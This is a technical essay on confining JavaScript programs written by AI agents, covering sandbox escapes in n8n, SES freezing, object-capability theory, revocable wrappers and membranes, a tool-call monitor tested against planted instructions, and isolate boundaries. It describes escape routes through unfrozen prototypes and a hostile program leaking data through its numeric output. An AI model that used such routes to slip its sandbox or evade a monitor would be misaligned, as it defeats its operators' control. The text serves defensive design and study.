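n8n's newer expression engine runs each expression in a separate isolate, which should keep the server's built-ins out of reach without any freezing. But the server still has to pass workflow data to the isolate. NVD's *CVE-2026-72769 Detail* describes a flaw in how the engine gave expressions access to the elements of arrays. An expression could obtain a reference to one of the server's own built-ins, tamper with its prototype and so disrupt the main n8n process for everyone.

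The advisory, dated 22 July in GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026), lists denial of service as the only consequence. That is less serious than the escapes from n8n's older filter, which let attackers run commands on the server. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.67, 2.31.5 and 2.32.1, before making the engine the default in August.

n8n's temporary advice for the two flaws conflicted, and only an update dealt with both. n8n suggested switching to the newer engine to avoid the flaw in the old one. Corgea records that for the flaw in the newer engine, which became public on the same day, n8n suggested disabling that engine if an alternative was available.

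Freezing the server's intrinsics would probably have prevented the disruption, since the expression could not have altered the prototype. It would not have fixed the leak, because the expression would still have held an object that belonged to the server.

n8n did freeze built-ins for its Code step, but not all of them. NixOS's *n8n before 1.123.69 Code Node Sandbox Escape via Function.prototype Pollution* describes an escape that was possible because n8n had left the sandbox's function prototype unfrozen. The escape also required the operator to have allowed programs to load certain modules. NixOS's *n8n before 1.123.69 Remote Code Execution via EventEmitter Prototype Pollution* describes a second gap. n8n's freezing routine covered functions on the global object but missed objects inside Node.js's own modules. Programs by different users shared these objects, so one user's change persisted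 when the next user's program ran. n8n closed both gaps in versions 1.123.69, 2.33.4 and 2.34.1.

Freezing only the objects that a host's developers thought of has the same problem as a denylist, because anything they forgot stays unprotected. `lockdown` and `harden` reduce this risk by following references from one object to the next, but a host may still pass a guest a module or other object that its developers forgot to harden.

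### What freezing breaks

Some libraries modify built-ins while they run, for example to add a method to all arrays. These changes fail after `lockdown`. A host that trusts such a library can run the library's changes before freezing, but then somebody has to find all such code and put it in the right order. Endo also recommends loading SES as a separate script on web pages, because a compromised build tool that combined SES with other code could undo its protection.

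Frozen prototypes also break code that doesn't try to modify any built-in. The following program wants to give one object its own `toString` method.

```js
"use strict";
Object.freeze(Object.prototype);

const price = { amount: 12 };
price.toString = () => "12 euros"; // throws an error
```

Assigning a new `toString` method to `price` fails even though `price` itself isn't frozen. `price` inherits a `toString` from the frozen prototype, and JavaScript doesn't allow an assignment to override an inherited read-only property. Developers of the language call this rule the "override mistake". Outside strict mode the assignment fails silently, which can make the problem harder to track down.

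The program works if it defines the property with `Object.defineProperties` instead of assigning to it. According to Endo, most ordinary JavaScript runs without problems after `lockdown`, the exceptions almost always involve this rule, and library authors are generally willing to make the change. The difficulty for an agent's host depends on what the programs load. A model that writes a short program from scratch can follow an instruction to avoid the problem and can correct the code if the error occurs. A program that depends on many existing packages may fail in code that neither the model nor the host wrote.

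### Compartments in the standard and frozen intrinsics in Node.js

Many of these difficulties arise because SES is a library on top of an engine that doesn't implement compartments. Warner expected confinement to become easier to get right once engines implemented it themselves. Whether they do depends largely on TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard.

The committee has made little visible progress on compartments. Farias's *Compartments* lists the proposal at Stage 1, which means that the committee has agreed to explore the problem. The proposal reached this stage in April 2020 and would have to pass through several more to become part of the language. TC39's *Module & ModuleSource API* (December 2022), the draft text for part of the proposal, is also marked Stage 1. The proposal would let a host decide what dynamic import does inside a compartment, so there would be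 no need to search source text for dynamic imports.

Its supporters have since turned to proposing smaller pieces. Endo's *new Global* proposes only a way to create a new global object with its own `eval` and `Function`. In 2025, the supporters were planning to present it for Stage 1. Moddable's XS engine implements compartments itself, but hosts that use V8 or a browser need the shim.

Node.js can freeze its intrinsics without SES, using the `--frozen-intrinsics` option added in version 11.12. The option was still experimental in version 26.5, with a warning that code may break. Modules that the operator preloads run before the freeze, so they can still add missing features. The option does not create compartments, and programs can still reach `process` and the module loader. It also freezes only the main context's intrinsics, so a program that a host runs in a new context with the `vm`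 module gets a separate, unfrozen set.

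## Passing capabilities: how authority is granted, narrowed and withdrawn

Once a host has removed ambient authority and frozen the shared built-ins, a program's power over the outside world depends on the references the host passes to it. To choose those references well, the host's developer has to know how they can spread.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) describes an operating system in which every running program has a list of capabilities. Each entry names an object, such as a section of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it. A program that starts another supplies the new program's list.

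Mark Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), applies this idea to the objects of a programming language. In its object-capability model, objects affect one another only by sending messages along references, and a message may carry further references. The language must prevent programs from forging references or reading another object's private state. It must also have no mutable variables that every object shares, which is why hosts freeze JavaScript's intrinsics.

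Under these rules, an object *p* can hold a reference to an object *c* for only four reasons:

- **Initial conditions:** *p* already referred to *c* when the analysis began.
- **Parenthood:** *p* created *c*.
- **Endowment:** another object that referred to *c* created *p* and gave it the reference at creation.
- **Introduction:** another object that referred to both *p* and *c* sent *p* a message containing the reference to *c*.

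An object can drop or rearrange references by changing its own variables, but it cannot gain any that way. A function's result counts as an introduction, because the caller in effect sends along an object that will receive the answer. Endo's list for compartments follows from the same rules. Globals and modules are endowments, and arguments and return values are introductions.

These rules do not cover simple data such as numbers and text, because anyone who can work out a number has it. Miller points out that this applies to a private key as much as to the number 7. An access token stored in a file is also data, so a program that reads the file can copy the token anywhere it can send text. The token gives the program power only if the program, or someone it can send the token to, can reach a service that accepts the token.

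### Calculating what a program can reach

The four rules put a limit on a program's authority that anyone can calculate without reading the program. Let *H*₀ be the set of objects the program refers to when it starts. Then add whatever those objects refer to, and repeat:

*H*ₖ₊₁ = *H*ₖ ∪ {*y* : some object in *H*ₖ refers to *y*}

When a step adds nothing new, *R* contains every existing object the program could ever hold. This follows by the same induction that justifies removing ambient authority. Miller and Jonathan Shapiro summarise it in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

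Suppose a host runs an agent's program that summarises a folder of documents. The host's system has six relevant objects:

| Object | Refers to |
|---|---|
| Program | Folder, report, formatter |
| Folder | None of the others |
| Report | None of the others |
| Formatter | Network, to download fonts |
| Network | None of the others |
| Customer database | None of the others |

The program starts with *H*₀ = {folder, report, formatter}. The formatter refers to the network, so *H*₁ = {folder, report, formatter, network}. The next step adds nothing, so *R* = *H*₁. The program cannot reach the database. However, it might be able to send the folder's contents over the network, even though the host never gave it a network connection.

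Now suppose the host gives the formatter a fixed set of fonts and removes the formatter's reference to the network before the program starts. The calculation stops at once, with *R* = {folder, report, formatter}. The program can still read the folder and write the report, but it cannot reach the network through any sequence of calls.

The order matters because if the formatter had already passed the network object to the program, the program would keep its own reference after the formatter's was removed. The limit also holds only if nothing outside *R* introduces anything new. The host has references to both the program and the database, so it could connect them by mistake. Another program that shares the formatter could also pass it an object that later reaches the first program.

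In the first version of the example, the program has no permission to use the network directly but may have authority over it through the formatter. How much depends on what the formatter does. If it only downloads fonts from one fixed address, the program can do little with it, but a calculation based only on references has to assume the worst. Miller relates three quantities:

actual eventual authority ⊆ limit using known behaviour ⊆ limit using references alone

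The first is impractical to calculate because it depends on what every program will do. To calculate the second, the host examines the few objects it wrote or trusts, such as the formatter, and assumes that everything else is hostile. The third is easy to calculate but often too cautious. All three ignore covert channels such as timing.

### Narrowing a capability

Attenuation means giving a program an object that offers only part of another object's power. Suppose the host's `inbox` object can list, read, change and delete the files in one folder, and its `summary` object can read and write one report. The agent only needs to read the folder and write the report.

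```js
const makeReader = (folder) => harden({
  list: () => folder.list().join("\n"),
  read: (name) => folder.read(String(name)),
});
const makeWriter = (file) => harden({
  write: (text) => { file.write(String(text)); },
});

const box = new Compartment({
  globals: { folder: makeReader(inbox), report: makeWriter(summary) },
  __options__: true,
});
```

The program can call `folder.read`, but `folder` has no method for deleting or changing a file. The reader keeps `inbox` in a private variable, which JavaScript doesn't let outside code read. Only text crosses the boundary in either direction, so a call can't give the program a more powerful object.

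This wrapper is now part of the trusted base, and so is the `read` method it calls. If `inbox.read` accepted names that lead outside the folder, the program could read other files, and the host would again have separated naming a file from the authority to read it. But a bug in `makeWriter` can damage only the report, because the wrapper refers to nothing else. If the equivalent check in an operating system's kernel failed, every user would be at risk.

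A wrapper can also enforce rules that depend on circumstances, such as allowing only one write or setting a maximum length. A program that holds a capability can narrow it further before passing it on, without asking an administrator, but it cannot pass on more authority than the original capability gives.

### Withdrawing a capability

A plain reference lasts as long as its holder keeps it. To withdraw access later, the host has to put a forwarding object between the program and the resource before granting access. Miller credits this pattern, the caretaker, to David Redell's work in 1974.

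```js
function makeRevocable(writer) {
  let target = writer;
  return {
    facet: harden({
      write: (text) => {
        if (target === null) throw new Error("revoked");
        target.write(text);
      },
    }),
    revoke: () => { target = null; },
  };
}

const { facet, revoke } = makeRevocable(makeWriter(summary));
```

The host gives `facet` to the program as its `report` and keeps `revoke`. After the host calls `revoke`, the program still holds the facet, but every attempt to write through it fails. If the program has shared the facet with other programs, they lose access too, even if the host has no record of them, because they all depend on the same `target`.

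Revoking a capability doesn't undo what a program has already done with it. Any report the program wrote remains, and the program keeps any text it has read. An operation that has started may also finish after the revocation. When several machines check access, one that hasn't yet received notice of a revocation may continue to accept the old capability, according to *SADRA* (2026), a design for data centres that pool their hardware. SADRA therefore makes the controller next to the resource responsible for the final decision.

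### Membranes

The caretaker works only if the resource never returns a reference that bypasses it. Suppose the folder has an `open` method that returns a file object, and the program reads the file by calling a method on that object. Revoking access to the folder would stop the program from opening more files, but the program could still read any file it had already opened.

A membrane solves this by wrapping everything that passes through it in either direction and connecting all the wrappers to one switch. The following version is simplified.

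```js
function makeMembrane(root) {
  let live = true;
  const wrap = (x) => {
    if (Object(x) !== x) return x; // text, numbers and other simple values
    if (typeof x !== "function") {
      return harden(Object.fromEntries(
        Object.entries(x).map(([key, value]) => [key, wrap(value)])));
    }
    return harden((...args) => {
      if (!live) throw new Error("revoked");
      try { return wrap(x(...args.map((arg) => wrap(arg)))); }
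      catch { throw new Error("call failed"); }
    });
  };
  return { outside: wrap(root), revoke: () => { live = false; } };
}

const { outside, revoke } = makeMembrane({
  folder: harden({ open: (name) => inbox.open(String(name)) }),
  report: makeWriter(summary),
});
```

The host gives the program `outside.folder` and `outside.report`. When the program opens a file, the membrane wraps the file object before returning it. A single call to `revoke` then disables the folder, the report and every open file. The code replaces errors from the host's side because an error is an object and could carry a reference across the membrane. Simple values pass unwrapped because the host can't take back information the program has already received.

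This version handles only objects whose methods don't use `this`, and it can't handle promises or objects that contain themselves. A general membrane needs JavaScript's `Proxy` feature and far more code. vm2 used the same technique, and its record shows how hard it is to wrap everything. But an object that vm2 failed to wrap could give code access to all the host's powers, while a gap in this membrane exposes only what `inbox` and `summary` can reach.

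### What researchers have proved

The argument from the four rules is informal, and a real language may break it. Sergio Maffeis, John Mitchell and Ankur Taly gave a mathematical version for parts of JavaScript in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010). They studied web pages that run components from several outside developers one after another. Suppose component *i* has authority to write the memory locations *W*ᵢ, to read the locations *R*ᵢ, and to perform the actions *A*ᵢ in total, and let *F* be the set of forbidden actions. The components are isolated if

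- *W*ᵢ ∩ *R*ⱼ = ∅ whenever *i* runs before *j*;
- *A*ᵢ ∩ *F* = ∅ for every *i*.

The first condition prevents a component from leaving anything behind that a later one could read. The second protects the page itself.

These conditions concern the authority that components have at the start, which could grow as they run. Maffeis and colleagues therefore call a language authority safe if it meets two requirements. First, a program can change another's authority only by writing something that the other has authority to read. Second, any increase in the other's authority must come from authority the writing program already had or from newly created resources. They proved that the two starting conditions guarantee isolation in any authority-safe language, and that every capability-safe language is authority safe. Their definition of capability safety yields formal versions of Miller's four rules.

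They then proved that the core of Cajita is capability safe. Cajita was the restricted form of JavaScript at the centre of Google's Caja project. The proof has several assumptions:

- The components run in sequence, so it does not cover programs that take turns.
- The language is the 1999 version of JavaScript.
- The result concerns Cajita's design, in a simplified form, and not Google's code.
- The functions through which Cajita programs read and write properties never return certain dangerous built-ins, such as `eval`.

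The host also has to give the components capabilities that don't overlap. The theorem guarantees nothing about two programs that share a changeable object.

Maffeis and colleagues also proved authority safety for a second subset of JavaScript, which uses a filter, inserted checks and read-only built-ins instead of following the object-capability model. Isolation can therefore be proved without capabilities. However, a program's authority in this subset depends heavily on the current contents of memory, so there is no simple list of capabilities to review.

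Reachability alone isn't enough to show that the wrappers above are safe. The reader refers to `inbox`, so `inbox` is in *R*, along with its power to delete files. Proving that the program can't delete anything requires reasoning about what the reader does when unknown code calls it. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, developed a program logic for this, a set of rules for proving statements about code. They used it to verify caretakers and membranes with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. The guarantee holds whatever the untrusted code does, as long as the trusted code gives it only properly wrapped values. The proofs apply to a small model language, not to JavaScript.

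More recent work extends the method. *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025) covers trusted code that calls unknown code and may be called back before it finishes. Its logic uses capabilities to limit what the unknown code can affect, in languages that protect objects' private state. *Cerisier* (2026) builds on a logic for processors that enforce capabilities in hardware, and *Griotte* (2026) proves a general specification for unknown machine code running in compartments on such a processor. Both assume the real processor matches the mathematical model.

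For a host that runs agents' programs in V8, these proofs support the design but don't show that the engine, the SES library or the host's own wrappers are correct. Odersky and colleagues instead use a compiler to track the capabilities in each program before the program runs.

### The objection that capabilities can't be confined

For decades, some security researchers held that capability systems could not solve Lampson's confinement problem. Earl Boebert made an influential argument for this view in 1984. He described two programs, one with low clearance and one with high clearance. Information may flow up but not down, so the high program may read the low memory area but not write to it. The low program holds a capability to write to the low area and stores a copy of that capability there. The high program reads the copy and can now write secrets into the low area.

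Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. In most capability systems they can't, because the kernel or the language distinguishes capabilities from data. The system can then let the high program read data in the low area without letting capabilities pass between the levels. KeyKOS, a capability operating system, achieved confinement in practice, as a critic of capabilities acknowledged in 1988.

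The reply holds for references inside a JavaScript engine, because a program can't write an object reference into a text report for another program to pick up. But many credentials that agents use, including access tokens and secret web addresses, are text, and Boebert's argument still applies to them. Endo also uses large random numbers to represent capabilities between machines. A program that can read such a number can pass it on through any channel that carries text, so hosts should give programs local objects instead of these numbers.

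Two programs that can communicate can share authority without passing a capability, because one can act on the other's requests. To prevent this, the host has to limit their communication. Miller and Shapiro show how to do so with a pair of objects that share a variable. The first object can only store a number in the variable and the second can only read it, so numbers pass only from the first to the second, and capabilities cannot pass at all.

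Confinement also requires the host to create the program itself. Miller and Shapiro compare buying a calculator in a sealed box with using one on its maker's website. The customer can check that no wires leave the box, but can't tell what the website is connected to. An agent's host receives code as text and chooses every reference the program starts with, so it can confine the program. The host can't confine a cloud-hosted model this way, because the model already runs elsewhere with connections the host doesn't control.

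### The objection that capabilities can't be revoked

Access through a capability can be revoked, although Miller and colleagues agree that nobody can remove a reference from the program that holds it. In the caretaker pattern, the program keeps its reference to the facet, but the facet stops working when access is revoked. Other researchers concluded that access is permanent because they considered only which references exist, not what the objects do.

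The forwarding pattern makes it harder to see who can use a resource. Two researchers proposed that a security officer should be able to list everyone with access to a compromised object. Such a list would show only the forwarding object, not the programs that use the resource through it. Miller regards this omission as a fault in analyses that consider only permissions, but an operator investigating an incident still needs to know which programs those are. The host can identify them by keeping a record of each forwarder it creates and logging calls.

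Peter Gutmann, a computer security researcher, argued more broadly in a 2015 message to a cryptography mailing list that one can "demolish" all sorts of myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing theoretical solutions that may not work in practice. This criticism is unconvincing on whether confinement and revocation are possible, because working systems had implemented both. It is stronger on whether ordinary developers will remember to build the necessary wrappers, which the existence of KeyKOS doesn't settle.

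### Grants that outlast the task

Planning for revocation is more important with agents. Kris Kowal, who works on Endo, has said that a capability granted to one agent may spread to others, so developers have to design revocability in from the start. If the host hands out a direct reference, it can't put a forwarder in front of the copies later.

A grant that does not spread may still last too long. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that keep access to a file or tool after finishing the part of the task that needed it. In one example, an agent adding a time limit to a program's interface briefly needs a second file to make a matching change. A fixed allowlist would leave that file open for the rest of the task, and text planted later could lead the agent to misuse it.

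Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, a monitor that controls each tool call. A written contract specifies what the agent may use at the start, what it may request, what ends each grant and what is always forbidden. When the agent requests the second file and the contract allows it, PORTICO creates a temporary handle for that file and adds it to the agent's tools. After the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle and rejects any attempt to reuse it. PORTICO uses only trusted events, such as the result of a test it ran itself, to decide when a grant ends, so model output stating that the work is unfinished can't extend the grant.

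The main experiments used the model Qwen3-Coder 30B. To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent later tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while the other version allowed them all. In six further cases, the model received a planted instruction to reuse an expired grant to change files, alter a repository's settings or contact the network. All six harmful actions succeeded without revocation and none with it.

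These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old grants. The comparison version was designed to allow reuse, and Santos-Grueiro says the tests do not estimate how often attacks would succeed. The agent completed all 14 tasks in real code repositories without a forbidden action under every arrangement, including full access.

Limiting authority also reduced the number of tasks the agent finished. In a set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, many required access beyond the initial grant:

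| Arrangement | Runs completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowlist | 97% | 92% |
| PORTICO without further grants | 21% | 100% |
| PORTICO with temporary grants | 87% | 100% |

Temporary grants thus recovered most of the work that a narrow initial grant had blocked. The last column partly reflects the experiment's design, which used the same contract to control the agent and to score it. In a supplementary test on real repositories, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, compared with all 42 without revocation. Some contracts ended grants too early or offered no trusted way to renew them, and in other cases the model didn't request a new grant. A contract that permits too much is harder to notice, because PORTICO enforces the contract as written.

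PORTICO's guarantees cover only tool calls that pass through the monitor. If an agent's program can open files directly, removing a handle does not prevent that access. The monitor must also check a handle immediately before each action, or a call approved just before the grant ended could still take effect afterwards.

When several agents share access to a resource, the host has to decide which of them lose it when a grant is withdrawn. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that records which agent delegated authority to which. If two agents have independently given a third agent access to a resource, withdrawing one grant leaves the other valid. A host can get the same result by creating a separate forwarder for each grant. To be able to withdraw everyone's access at once, it needs another forwarder directly in front of the resource.

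### Asking for a capability by name

A host can't always predict what an agent will need, so it has to grant some capabilities during the task. Endo includes an example system, the Pet Dæmon, that lets people send, receive and use capabilities under names they can understand. Unlike a file path, such a name works only for someone who already holds the capability it stands for. Endo Familiar, a 2026 prototype, applies this approach to AI agents. An agent that needs something asks for a named capability instead of starting with access to everything its user can reach.

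The prototype shows that an agent can work through explicit requests, but only a study of users' choices could show whether people will grant the right things. A request for a named capability is more specific than a request to run an unfamiliar command, since the user can see which resource is involved. But if requests are frequent, approving them could become as routine as approving Claude Code's permission prompts. A user who approves a request for "documents" without checking what the name covers may give the agent a whole disk when it needed one folder.

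## The measures compared on one agent task

Suppose a company asks an agent to total the month's invoices. The agent writes a JavaScript program that reads the invoices from a folder, adds up the amounts and posts the sum to the company's accounting service. The task needs very little authority, so it is easy to see what each of the three capability measures contributes.

### What the invoice program needs

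The program has to list and read the files in one folder and send one number to the accounting service. It also needs JavaScript's ordinary built-ins and a little time and memory. It doesn't need the service's access token, because the host can send the number for it.

If the program runs unconfined in Node.js, it can access the user's files, the network, other programs and the shared built-ins, just as the five-line program that adds up prices can. One of those files may contain the accounting token, which might also allow the program to delete past entries.

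With capabilities, the host instead gives the program two objects. The first comes from `makeReader`, the folder wrapper described earlier. The second accepts a single total, in cents, of up to €50,000.

```js
// The host
const invoices = makeReader(invoiceFolder);
let posted = false;
const accounts = harden({
  postTotal(cents) {
    if (posted || !Number.isInteger(cents) || cents < 0 || cents > 5_000_000) {
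      throw new Error("refused");
    }
    posted = true;
    sendToAccounting(cents);
  },
});

// The agent's program
let total = 0;
for (const name of invoices.list().split("\n")) {
  total += JSON.parse(invoices.read(name)).cents;
}
accounts.postTotal(total);
```

Suppliers write the invoices, so one could plant text that redirects the agent. The comparison therefore assumes the program may be hostile.

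### Five arrangements

With only a denylist, the program opens the files and contacts the service itself. If the program's text matches no entry on the list, it has all the authority of an unconfined process.

Suppose the host drops the filter and gives the program an empty global object, but leaves the built-ins unfrozen. The names `process` and `fetch` no longer work, so a program can't use them by mistake. But a hostile program can still reach every power the host removed by going through the shared function prototype. A legitimate program can read invoices only if the host passes them in as text.

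If the host only calls `lockdown`, the program can't alter the host's arrays or use that route through the function prototype. This doesn't confine the program, because `process`, `fetch` and the module loader are still available by name. It can also use the module loader to load Node.js's own libraries, whose objects may be unfrozen, as they were in n8n's Code step.

Passing `invoices` and `accounts` into an ordinary environment helps only with honest programs, because a hostile one can ignore both objects and open files directly. It can also sabotage the wrappers, for example by replacing `Number.isInteger` with a function that always returns true. `postTotal` will then accept text, because JavaScript evaluates both `"abc" < 0` and `"abc" > 5_000_000` as false, and the program could send the contents of every invoice as its "total".

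*NodeShield* (2025) describes a system that limits what each package in a Node.js application can use, and identifies the same danger in the system's own checks. A package could replace the array method that looks up permitted imports, so the system saves references to the original methods before any untrusted code runs. Objects that the host passes into a sandbox also need protection. In an example from the *vm2* documentation, a host shares an `add` function and the sandboxed program replaces it with subtraction, so the host's own `add(1, 1)` returns 0.

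When the host combines all three measures, the program can reach only its own objects, the frozen built-ins and the two wrappers. The folder and the function that contacts the accounting service are behind the wrappers, so the program can affect them only in the ways the wrappers allow. It can still post a wrong total. It can also hide information in the total, as Lampson's dishonest service did in its bill. There are 5,000,001 acceptable amounts, so the number carries at most

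log₂ 5,000,001 ≈ 22 bits,

enough to spell four letters. Without the limit of one post, the program could send a whole invoice this way, a few letters at a time.

The table gives the result for a hostile program.

| Harm | Denylist only | Empty global object only | Frozen built-ins only | Capabilities passed in only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading unrelated secrets | Stops listed forms | Open through the function prototype | Open through the module loader | Open through the module loader | Stopped |
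| Altering the host through shared objects | Stops listed forms | Open | Built-ins protected, other shared objects open | Open | Stopped |
| Contacting other services | Stops listed forms | Open through the function prototype | Open through `fetch` | Open through `fetch` | Stopped |
| Misusing the accounting service | Stops listed forms | Open if the program finds the token | Open if the program finds the token | Open if the program finds the token or breaks the wrapper | Limited to one wrong total |
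| Exhausting memory or time | Stops obvious cases | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Exploiting an engine flaw | Stops known patterns | Open | Open | Open | Open |

"Stopped" assumes that the engine, SES and the host's wrappers work correctly.

Two of the measures aren't enough either. With an empty global object and narrow capabilities but no freezing, the program can still use the route through the function prototype. With frozen built-ins and narrow capabilities but an ordinary global object, it can still call `fetch`. An empty global object and frozen built-ins together confine the program, but it can do the task only if the host supplies the invoices as text and posts the returned number itself. That may be the best design for a small folder, but it becomes awkward when the program has to choose which of several thousand files to read.

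Tests of *NodeShield* support the claim that the measures depend on one another. The system gives each package its own global names and controls its imports, but it doesn't freeze the built-ins, because some harmless packages modify them to add missing features. In the tests, 27 of 29 known sandbox escapes failed. The other two only altered prototypes, which freezing the built-ins would prevent.

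*NodeShield* also grants powers in broad categories, such as all file access or all network access. In tests on 67 samples of malicious packages, it could have stopped 66, though some only if a developer had first refused powers the package appeared to need. The remaining sample was a harmful update to the node-ipc package, whose previous, harmless version already used files and the network. A narrower grant, such as one folder and one service, might have stopped the update.

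### What a separate isolate, process or machine adds

The problems in the last two rows of the table remain because a compartment shares its engine with the host. The host can isolate the program further by running it in a separate engine.

| Environment | What the program has to itself | What it still shares with the host | Flaws that could let it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment | Global object | Built-ins, memory, thread and process | An unfrozen object, unblocked syntax or an engine flaw |
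| Isolate | Global object, built-ins and JavaScript memory | Process, and often the thread | An engine flaw or a flaw in the bridge |
| Process | All its memory and its own copy of the engine | Kernel, and any files or settings it inherits | A kernel flaw or excessive permissions |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel | Hypervisor and hardware | A flaw in the hypervisor or in the emulated devices |

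A separate process protects the host's memory but doesn't by itself remove any authority. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* explains that a new Linux process normally inherits its parent's user identity and open files, and may receive secrets in its settings. The process can therefore start with a connection to the accounting database. The operator has to remove these powers separately, just as a host has to empty a global object.

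Freezing matters much less in an isolate. *Heaps of Built-ins* (Haynes, 2026) explains that the guest and the host have different array prototypes, so changing one does not affect the other. The guest's `Function` creates code only on the guest's side, and no chain of references leads from the guest's objects to the host's. Freezing is still useful if two parties' programs run in the same isolate, or if the host reuses an isolate and one program's changes could affect the next.

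An isolate only partly protects against resource exhaustion. The documentation of *isolated-vm*, the library that vm2's developer once recommended as a replacement, describes the library's memory limit as a guideline. A determined attacker could use two to three times the limit before the library stops the program. V8 also handles running out of memory poorly, so a hostile program may crash the whole process. The documentation therefore advises running isolates in a different process from anything critical.

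Output needs a limit too, because the host has to store or read whatever the program prints. The untrusted-code policy in GraalVM, a runtime for several programming languages, requires hosts to limit both memory and output.

Containing an attack that exploits an engine flaw requires a boundary outside the engine. Cloudflare warns that workerd, the open-source runtime for its Workers, "is not a hardened sandbox", and tells users to run possibly malicious code inside something stronger, such as a virtual machine. On its own servers, Cloudflare runs several copies of the runtime on each machine and separates customers by how much it trusts them, according to its *Security model*. For example, free and enterprise customers never share a process. This limits whose data is at risk if an attacker finds a new flaw in V8.

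### The bridge still needs narrow capabilities

Even in a virtual machine, the invoice program has to receive invoices and send a total. If the operator gives the machine the accounting token and an open network connection, the program has more authority than it would in a compartment with only the two wrappers.

Cloudflare's bridge between isolates follows the object-capability model. According to Cloudflare's *Visibility and Security Model*, each side can call only the objects and functions that the other has explicitly given it. *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* (Varda, 2025) says that these objects usually point back to the parent Worker, which acts as a supervisor and can forward requests to outside services. In the invoice task, the parent would hold the accounting token and offer `postTotal`. It would need the same checks as before, since a parent that forwarded every request unchecked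 would be a confused deputy.

The host must also avoid returning secrets. Cloudflare's bridge hides the private state of objects built from certain classes, but it copies all of a plain object's own properties. If the host stored its accounting settings in a plain object and returned that object to report a payment's status, the program would also receive the token.

*isolated-vm* offers two ways to expose a function. A callback copies its arguments and results, while a `Reference` is a more flexible handle to a value in another isolate. The documentation recommends callbacks as easier and safer, and warns that an attacker who obtains one of the library's own handles can usually take over the host process. Three callbacks, for listing, reading and posting, would be enough for the invoice program.

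In August 2026, the security firm Endor Labs disclosed a critical flaw in the bridge, the code that *isolated-vm* uses to copy data between isolates. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Isolated-vm Vulnerability Leads to RCE on Host*, sharing a single `Reference` with an untrusted program was enough to expose the host. The maintainer fixed the flaw in versions 6.2.0 and 7.0.1. Haynes, writing for Endor Labs, says that V8's separation of memory held and that the fault lay in the code around it. The bridge is therefore part of the trusted base, and each thing the host exposes gives an attacker more of the bridge to test.

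### Costs in speed, compatibility and effort

No published study measures all these arrangements on the same task, but separate figures indicate where the overhead occurs. *NodeShield* increased the response time of six long-running servers by 0.3 to 2% and reduced the number of requests they could handle by up to 12%. Memory use rose by 43 to 251%. Short command-line programs slowed down more, taking 32 to 434% longer, because most of the work happens at start-up. An agent's invoice program is also short, so the command-line results are more relevant to it, although it creates far fewer environments than an application with a hundred packages.

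Most of this overhead comes from creating separate environments, not from checking permissions. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (2021) describes a modified version of Node.js that checked imports and property accesses without creating such environments. The modified version slowed 20 applications by an average of 0.2%, too little to distinguish from noise.

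*Frozen Prototypes* reports that in Chrome 60, freezing the built-in array prototype made two array methods four to five times slower in a small benchmark. V8's developers fixed this for Chrome 62. Agoric's documentation still lists an option to speed up code in trusted environments by making `harden` do nothing. A host that runs agent-written code can't use this option safely, because the guest code could then alter the objects it receives.

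The time that capabilities add to a program depends on how often the program uses them. Cloudflare says that a call from one Worker to another usually stays in the same thread and is almost as fast as an ordinary function call. Salesforce's *Benchmark Lightning Locker Effect on JavaScript Code* gives an example that ran 16 times faster without the company's security layer, because the code altered a web page inside nested loops. The invoice program makes one call for each invoice and two more, so even slow calls would add little time.

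Stronger boundaries generally take longer to start. By Cloudflare's figures, a container takes hundreds of milliseconds to start and uses hundreds of megabytes of memory, while an isolate needs only a few of each. Anthropic's deployment guide says that Firecracker, which runs lightweight virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of additional memory. The memory figure covers only what the virtual machine adds, so it isn't directly comparable with Cloudflare's figure for containers.

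The guide also covers gVisor, which handles most of the requests a container would otherwise send to the host's kernel. It barely slows pure computation, but programs that open and close many files, such as one that reads thousands of small invoices, can run 10 to 200 times slower. The host could avoid the slowdown by reading the files outside gVisor and passing in the text.

*NodeShield* was compatible with 83 of the 86 packages and applications tested. Two of the three failures came from code that uses `instanceof` to recognise arrays. Such code works in compartments, but they have a different compatibility problem, the override mistake. Containers and virtual machines can run almost any language or tool, whereas Cloudflare recommends JavaScript for short programs in its isolates because other languages load and run more slowly there.

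The host's main work is writing and reviewing the wrappers. The invoice task needs about a dozen lines, which the host can reuse every month. Reviewing what existing packages may do takes longer. An average *NodeShield* policy listed 64 powers for 78 packages. When developers only updated packages they already used, they had to review fewer than one new power per change on average. When newly added packages were included, the average ranged from 0.7 to 12.8 new powers per change across the six projects.

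### Where a denylist still helps

Once all three measures are in place, a denylist that blocks the words `fetch` and `process` adds no protection, because the program already has no access to those objects. It would still reject a harmless program that stored the current step in a variable called `process`. AI Engineer argues that an additional layer helps only if it independently closes or contains a route of attack. A filter for powers the program already lacks does neither, though it can serve as an alarm.

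A filter is more useful against the remaining harms in the table's last column. When Cloudflare's pattern scan finds a match, the company either blocks the program or puts it under additional sandboxing. Additional sandboxing suits a filter that may be wrong, because a false alarm then slows the task somewhat but doesn't stop it. SES's text search for dynamic imports also closes a gap that the capability measures leave.

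For the other remaining harms, a run-time check works better than a filter. A filter may detect an obvious endless loop, but a time limit stops every loop that runs too long. A filter can't determine from the program's text whether the total will be correct. `postTotal` receives the actual number, so the host can compare it with its own sum or ask a person to approve it.

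## Tests of capability confinement with AI agents

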